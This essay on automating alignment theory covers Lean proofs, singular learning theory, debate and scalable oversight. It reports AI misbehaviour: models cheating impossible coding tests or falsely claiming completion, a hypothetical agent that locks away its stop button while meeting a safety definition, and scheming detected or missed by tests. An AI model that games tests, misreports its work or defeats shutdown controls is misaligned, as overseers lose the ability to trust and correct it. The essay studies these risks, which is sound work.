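Resolution wanted the theorem for *singular learning theory*, the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's account of how a network's learning relates to the geometry of its errors. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), Jesse Hoogland, another of Resolution's founders, argues that people need a science of this kind to understand AI well enough to prevent disasters, as they did with steam engines.

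Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the right output is always 0. Its error is proportional to (ab)², so every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 has zero error. On a graph, those settings form two lines that cross at a *singularity*, a point where the set is not smooth.

Many settings of such a network are nearly perfect. If a and b each range from −1 to 1, about 5.6% of all settings have an error, (ab)², below 0.0001. If the error were a² + b² instead, which is zero at only one setting, the share would be about 0.008%. Watanabe's theory predicts how well the network will do on new data from how fast this share shrinks as the error threshold is lowered.

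The share is fairly easy to calculate when the error is a product of powers, such as a²b², but the errors of larger networks seldom have that form. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that, for a wide class of error functions, one can change coordinates so that near each point the error is a product of powers times a factor that is never zero. For example, substituting b = ta turns a² + b² into a²(1 + t²), and 1 + t² is never zero. A similar substitution handles the points where a = 0. The theorem is useful in geometry for the same reason. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Resolution of singularities*, it reduces many questions about singular spaces to questions about smooth ones.

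In his newsletter *Import AI 478*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) quotes Resolution's account of how it made the Lean proof. According to that account, a researcher first worked with AI agents on two plans, one short enough for a person to follow and a 112-page one that broke the proof into very small steps and stayed close to the published literature. The researcher then put one agent in charge of carrying out the plan. That agent started others to work out arguments on paper, write Lean and check that the work was staying on track. This took about a week and produced some 600,000 lines of Lean.

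Resolution estimates that it cost $135,000. The agents read about 100 billion tokens, mostly text they had already processed, and wrote about 300 million, or 500 for each line of finished code. A line of Lean usually needs no more than a few dozen tokens, so most of what the agents wrote must have been reasoning, instructions and drafts.

People supplied the parts that had no automatic check. They chose the theorem because they knew what they wanted to do with it, worked out the plans with the agents, and gave the agents written instructions based on the organization's earlier formalization projects. The mathematical ideas came from Hironaka and the people who have simplified his proof since 1964. Resolution reports that the agents needed little further help once the plan was written.

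By October, a week was not especially fast for a formalization. Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at the Sorbonne, and his collaborators had written hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean about the equations of fluid flow. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) reports that two groups of theorems took roughly 48 hours each to formalize, and that a 145-page research paper of his own took about 36 hours. In April he had not expected to be formalizing his own papers by the end of the year. Resolution's proof therefore shows that theorists, in alignment as in other fields, can now have a large, well-understood piece of mathematics put into Lean when they need it.

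Resolution says it has already used the library to extend parts of singular learning theory. It expects to automate more of the theory, for example to understand sampling better. The eventual aim is *patterning*, its term for shaping how models learn. So far, the library lets AI agents build on checked results without reproving them or taking them on trust.

The formal proof does not support the claim that the theory applies to real networks. Watanabe's main results are about Bayesian learning, which averages over all possible weights, whereas engineers adjust one set of weights step by step. Researchers have to find out by experiment and further theory how much of the geometry matters under ordinary training. The anonymous code that Bhatt and Kollár posted in December is of no direct use to the theory either, because it covers other number systems and a network's weights are real numbers.

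### Cheap proofs and good definitions

Theorists disagree about how much this will speed them up, and Resolution argued both sides in its 2026 launch post. The optimistic case is that theory and experiments together filter automated research better than experiments alone, because a wrong idea that survives one may fail the other. According to the post, researchers can gain as much from one proof as from a thousand experiments, and as much from a "pseudo-proof" as from several hundred.

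If proofs take little time and effort, a theorist can try out definitions quickly. She can write one down in the morning, use a prover to derive its most surprising consequences, and know by evening whether it is trivial, contradictory or too weak. ARC would have discarded its first version of the matching sampling principle within a day. Its stronger conjecture might have taken a few weeks instead of a person-year.

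The history of cryptography offers some support for this way of working. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a new nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, and it wants to give AI safety the kind of precise definitions that cryptography has. In RESI's view, cryptographers improve their definitions while they are building things with them. They may recognize the right concept only after designing a new protocol, or learn from a proof that something is impossible that they have to pose the problem differently. If so, a theorist doesn't need to know the right definition in advance, and faster proofs should help her find it.

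The same launch post also gives the pessimistic case. It says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that people learn through long experience and intensive mentorship to judge which theorems to prove. Resolution thinks machines can acquire this tacit knowledge too, but that they currently have less of it than the best human researchers. It plans to collect data on experts' choices so that models can learn from them.

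In *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the institute Forethought, explains why such training may be difficult. He distinguishes empirical research, which runs experiments; conceptual research, which tries to work out what people should aim for and how to measure it; and direct work, which makes a particular AI system safer. He expects empirical research to be the easiest to automate. Conceptual research is harder because it lacks a "verifiable signal about what constitutes progress".

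An experiment at Anthropic shows what AI systems can do when they have that signal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults in a language model, such as deception and flattery, each measured by public benchmarks. The agents proposed training methods, tested them and kept improving their scores. Their best methods did better than those of twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't help.

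But somebody had to decide what counts as deception and write a test for it before the agents could begin. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt classes benchmark design as conceptual work, although in practice the same people often do both. He also warns that if the measures are poor, improving an AI system's scores could leave it less aligned than a sensible method would have. ARC's test for estimators carried a similar risk, because a quasi-Monte Carlo method could have passed it.

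Cotton-Barratt's description fits some steps of theoretical work much better than others, because theorem proving has a signal of success. A prover can check whether a proof is complete, but it has no such test for whether "mechanistic" is the right idea. Provers can therefore help less with projects where more of the work lies in early steps like choosing that idea.

*Agent foundations*, which tries to create new theory for understanding minds, is a good example. Resolution has set up a team for it, whose current projects include understanding what concepts are and finding better foundations for game theory. Gillen, a member of the team, writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that using AI to speed up the research was one reason he joined, but that it isn't clear to him how much it will help.

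In theoretical work on *debate*, the difficulty comes after the proof, in applying the result to practical training. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks a winner, in the hope that honest arguments will win. A theorist might prove that the best strategies for both sides lead to safe behaviour. Resolution points out that this would be useless if practical training never reached those strategies. An AI prover could prove the theorem perfectly, but the proof wouldn't show whether training finds them.

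ARC's experience supports the optimists in that formal methods could have ruled out two bad formulations, and in one case they did. But it also supports the pessimists, because the replacements came, or will have to come, from people thinking about what an explanation of a network should do. Faster proofs reduce the time a theorist wastes on a bad definition, which helps a lot if she has plenty of other candidates but not much if she has none.

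### How discarded definitions fail

Recording why theorists give up their definitions could show which situation is more common. Old definitions are a poor test, because today's models were trained on posts explaining what was wrong with them. Theorists at several organizations could instead register each new definition with a page on its purpose. An AI prover would then spend a day looking for trivial proofs, contradictions and counterexamples to the conjectures that use the definition. The theorists would carry on as usual and record the reason whenever they dropped or changed a definition.

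If the prover had found most of the fatal flaws within that first day, easily obtained proofs would address much of the difficulty of getting definitions right. If most definitions passed but theorists later dropped them because they did not capture the intended idea, as happens with a test that admits quasi-Monte Carlo methods, the difficulty would lie in knowing what to define.

The number of definitions that last would also be informative. Suppose theorists with provers tried ten times as many candidate definitions as before, and after three years other groups were building on ten times as many definitions. Choosing definitions would then have been largely a matter of trial and error, and the provers would have made each trial take less work. If the number that lasted hardly changed, most of the extra candidates would have been bad, and research taste would still be limiting progress.

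A smaller test is already under way at ARC, which has tried for years to define "mechanistic" and is now putting more effort into conceptual work. A successful definition would have to exclude sampling and quasi-Monte Carlo methods, include cumulant propagation, and lead to theorems about trained networks. If someone finds one, the drafts will show whether a prover narrowed down a long list of candidates or a person saw what had been missing. An AI system might also propose the definition itself. The pessimists would then be right about where the difficulty lay, but it would not have taken a person to overcome it.

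## Who can judge alignment theory produced by AI

OpenAI's 6 October 2026 release of mathematics included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards such a proof for as long as her husband, Scott Aaronson, had known her. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes some of her texts to him that night. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She said it cited earlier work without explaining how that work could be used despite known impossibility results, and she called its central construction "some alien craziness". When she asked GPT-6 Astra to state two key claims properly, it had to combine passages from all over the paper.

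The result also came with a Lean proof, so once people had vetted the formal statement, she didn't have to trust the model that wrote the paper. In alignment theory, though, proving is one of about five steps. If an untrusted author supplies the definition or the argument for its relevance, no proof kernel can check either.

### A correct theorem about an unsafe agent

Suppose an AI system proposes a definition for agents that a human operator may need to switch off. An agent is *safe* if, after every possible sequence of events,

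if the operator is pressing the stop button, the agent stops.

The AI system then proves that if agents A and B are safe, a team that gives each turn to one of them, by any rule, is also safe. Whenever the operator presses the button, the turn belongs to either A or B, and either would stop. Lean would accept this proof, and engineers might find the theorem very useful, because they could approve small agents one at a time and build large systems out of them.

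An agent could begin by locking the door to the room where the button is, unless somebody is already pressing the button. This agent is safe by the definition because it would stop at once if anyone pressed the button, even though it has made sure that nobody can.

An agent might lock doors or lie to keep its operator from pressing the button. To exclude such agents, a reader might add a condition that a safe agent never makes a press less likely. That would also exclude good agents, because an operator has less reason to press the button when the agent does its job properly. The definition should exclude only the wrong ways of making a press less likely, so someone has to say what makes a way wrong. A prover could derive consequences from every version of the definition, but a person would have to recognize which were unacceptable. That is fairly easy with a one-line definition about a button,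 but it would be much harder with forty pages of definitions built on concepts an AI system had invented.

### What the Riemann proof implies for alignment

*Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) appeared three days after Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude had found. It replies to people who took the proof as a bad sign, including Timothy Gowers and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky had said in advance that a solution of the Riemann hypothesis would mark a dangerous threshold. As Snider summarizes the argument, models that can make such leaps in mathematics will soon make them in AI research, AI may then improve extremely fast, and current alignment methods will probably fail.

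Snider agrees that there is little time, but he doesn't think the proof makes disaster more likely. He considers it lucky that AI systems became superhuman at research before they could act autonomously across the real world, since the companies were training them for both. He also thinks their alignment has kept up with their abilities. Claude didn't persuade Alpöge to try an easier problem, and there were no reports of it breaking into a university's computers to look for somebody else's solution. Snider argues that if a system can understand a problem beyond human reach and then work through 175,000 Lean files, it might also be able to understand and work through the billions of features inside a neural network.

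The proof is better evidence of Claude's ability than of its trustworthiness. Claude had to produce something Lean would accept, so a persuasive mistake would have gained it nothing, whereas in conceptual work such a mistake can pass for success. AI systems have also behaved worse when they could not succeed honestly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Both models are now out of date, and newer ones may be more honest, but alignment theorists often don't know whether a task they set is possible.

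Random Developer, a commenter replying to Snider, suspects that the only alignment anyone will find is a weak kind that fails the first time a superintelligence has a strong incentive to break it. A superhuman AI researcher would report this, and people would tell it to try harder. If the commenter is right, that instruction is dangerous, because the system could satisfy it only with a theory that looks right but is wrong.

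Good behaviour so far is also only limited evidence about later systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

### Can people supervise work they could not do?

Many plans for aligning superintelligence rely on AI systems to do much of the work. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarizes an interview with the founder of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution, but somebody would then have to recognize it.

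Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, debated AI supervision for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky opened by saying he expected that neither today's human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

Yudkowsky argued against relying on human checking in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He claimed that people cannot foresee all the consequences of what a smarter system proposes, and that no output could be both simple enough for people to check and powerful enough to make the world safe. His case gets some support from the fact that experienced theorists have read one another's arguments for years and still disagree about how hard alignment is. They would probably disagree about an AI system's solution too.

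Irving works on *scalable oversight*, in which AI systems help supervise AI systems. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes the problem as giving useful feedback on work that people can't do or check alone. In the debate method, one AI system could defend the stop-button definition while another attacked it. The attacker could describe the agent that locks the door, and a judge who would never have thought of that agent could immediately see the problem. People can therefore judge some work they couldn't do, if something else finds the flaws.

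Irving told 80,000 Hours about experiments in which Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had people debate the answers to physics problems before a judge who didn't know them. A debater could win with a long, plausible argument that contained a mistake neither side could find. The honest debater might suspect a flaw, but the other could reply that anyone who knew of one could point to it. Barnes's group had fixed other weaknesses in the rules but got stuck on this one.

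Irving says that nobody has a good solution to this problem, and that nobody can yet prove that any current method would work, even for a simplified model of superintelligence. Experiments on current AI systems don't help much, because these systems can't sustain an argument beyond a few exchanges, whereas people can debate for hours. Irving and Yudkowsky seem to disagree more about whether the problem can be solved than about whether anyone has solved it.

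### Work that neither tests nor proofs can evaluate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks it is very important to automate alignment research and that "we have a real shot" at doing this safely, although there are many ways to fail (*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, 2025). In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, he explains that he calls research *conceptual* if experiments and formal methods don't help much in evaluating it, whatever kind of thinking went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because people could test it with mathematics and observations. By this standard, the Alignment Research Center's search for a definition of "mechanistic" is conceptual research, but a proof of its no-coincidence conjecture would not be.

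Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about alignment research that resembles biology or physics, because people have a decent record of evaluating such work and companies that want to automate science will have to solve the same difficulties. He is more worried about research that resembles philosophy. One commenter explains philosophy's worse record by comparing it with biology, where a few people often see the right answer early from indirect evidence, then collect more direct evidence until the others have to agree. Philosophers rarely get evidence like that, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise and hire others who think alike.

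Another commenter points out that when an AI system is asked whether a theory is missing an important concept, a reader can usually check a concept it names but can't check an answer that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replies that, unless the AI is deliberately holding back, this resembles asking one for a better network design, where people also can't tell what it failed to suggest. That is a good answer if the aim is to get useful ideas from AI systems. But an engineer who misses a better design only trains a less efficient model, while a theorist who misses the agent that locks the door may approve it.

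Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, also assume that the AI systems aren't trying to sabotage anything. They worry about *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people are good at it even though they can't fully explain how they do it. People are much worse at deciding what a set of experiments implies about a system that nobody has deployed yet.

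Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI systems' mistakes would be harder to spot. Training a system on reviewers' approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an AI system doing research might store a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

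A collection of sound results can also mislead. Suppose developers think it equally likely that a new AI system is or isn't scheming, and ten papers then each halve the odds that it is. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. But perhaps all ten rest on one assumption about how AI systems behave, which still has a 10% chance of being false, and are worthless if it is. The probability of scheming is then

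0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5,

or about 5%, which is some fifty times higher. Definitions create the same risk in theoretical work. An AI system could prove a hundred theorems about agents that stop when someone presses the button, and none of them would protect an operator from a locked door.

In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to give it up. But alignment researchers might learn that a safety argument was wrong only after somebody has deployed a dangerous system.

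Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train AI systems to do this work reliably, and neither is ready. Developers can train them on similar tasks that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over. Irving told 80,000 Hours about a case where it didn't. Sparrow, an early DeepMind chatbot, had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but when his team also trained it to write poetry, it would write horribly racist poems. Developers can also break a hard judgement into easier ones, but experts will still disagree about some of these, and someone has to combine them without counting the same evidence twice.

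### Anthropic's automated researchers

AI systems do very well at alignment research when somebody has already turned the judgement into a score. The Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues covered ten failures:

- sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty;
- giving in to jailbreaks and following instructions hidden in documents;
- power seeking, reward hacking, social bias and violations of privacy.

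Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They worked on small models, read the literature and could see one another's results. A separate program scored every attempt by how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed. If an attempt failed to improve even one benchmark, its total score was zero.

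The best method beat the untrained model on all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas, covering only seven of the failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the researchers' best idea for each. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, which inflates it.

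The finding that starting from a human idea didn't help comes from 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without. All the agents had read the same published research, so the finding shows only that they didn't need a person to set their direction, not that human ideas are useless.

A later test came closer to the situation that worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which AI systems align their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

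Even these measurements missed some harm. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities. Yet the models became worse at following instructions after training for each of the ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods passed because the test had too few questions to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. People could find the decline in the figures afterwards because somebody had measured instruction-following.

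Conceptual work has no such benchmarks. A theorist who asks an AI for 150 definitions of a safe agent gets no scores back, and if she scores them by her own judgement, the AI will learn what convinces her. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, AI systems search for methods, and people refine those methods.

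### Learning to judge when AI does the proving

That division of labour needs people with good judgement, and theorists have mostly developed theirs by proving things. Someone who spends a month failing to prove a theorem often discovers an assumption she hadn't noticed she was making. A student whose prover returns the proof in ten minutes misses that experience. She may learn more because she can study a hundred theorems instead of three, or she may learn to accept whatever the prover gives her.

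The best evidence on mathematics students comes from much younger ones. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school different kinds of help with practice problems. Pupils who used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than those with no AI, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints prepared by teachers did 127% better in practice than those with no AI, and about as well in the exam. So the harm depended on how the pupils used the chatbot. However, the exam tested whether they could solve school problems, which is quite a different skill from judging a definition.

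Experts can lose skills as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who look for growths in the bowel that may become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced AI assistance and 22.4% of the time afterwards. Patients and workloads may have changed over the same months, so AI may not explain the whole drop. Even a theorist who always has her prover will be like a doctor working without AI when she judges whether a definition is the right one, because the prover can't check that.

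Go is a more hopeful case. Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021, and found that the players' decisions improved after AI surpassed them. Players also tried more new moves, and these tended to be better. But the professionals still played their own games and used AI to study them. They also had a clear standard, since a good move is one that helps to win.

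These cases suggest that students should keep doing the part they need to learn and use AI for feedback on it. For a future theorist, that part is probably looking for flaws in definitions more than proving lemmas. She could write down what she expects to follow from a definition and describe the worst agent she thinks it allows, and only then use a prover to find out what follows. This would correct her mathematical expectations within an hour, but it wouldn't show her that a consequence was dangerous if she had failed to see it, so she would still need other people to challenge her judgment. Nobody has yet trained a theorist this way, so it is unknown whether such practice can replace years of proving.

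### A trial with planted errors

Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a set of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. A version for theory could use 60 short works, each with a definition, a theorem proved in Lean, and a page on why it matters for real AI systems. Half would contain a planted flaw. All the theorems would be true, so Lean would not detect the flaws. Some definitions would admit an unsafe agent, some arguments for relevance would depend on a false assumption, and some works would present several results as independent when they weren't.

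Four kinds of team would review the works: experienced theorists, theorists with AI help, able newcomers with AI help, and AI systems alone. Each team would describe any flaw it found and give a probability that the work was sound. The organizers would also count the sound works each team rejected, because a team that rejected everything would catch every flaw. Comparing AI-assisted newcomers with experts is called *sandwiching*, which *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains. If the newcomers did as well as the theorists, a shortage of experts would matter much less. If theorists found fewer flaws with AI help than without it, the help would be leading them to dismiss valid doubts.

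The same material could test how people learn to judge. Sixty new doctoral students would be randomly assigned to one of three groups for a year. One group would prove everything by hand, another would use a prover freely, and the third would use a prover but spend the time it saved looking for flaws in definitions. All of them would then review the 60 works with the same AI tools. If the third group did as well as the first, students could learn to judge without doing the proofs themselves. If the first did clearly best, the field would have to keep teaching people to prove things that machines can prove in minutes. With only twenty students in each group, the trial would miss small differences, and a year may be too short for large ones to appear.

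A serious drawback of planted flaws is that somebody had to think of them, and Bowkis and colleagues most fear errors that no reviewer would think of. The organizers could therefore mix in real work whose authors later found a fatal flaw but had not yet published the flaw, so that neither the reviewers nor the AI systems could have read about it. If teams caught 80% of the planted flaws and 30% of the real ones, a test using only planted flaws would have greatly overstated how well they judge real work.
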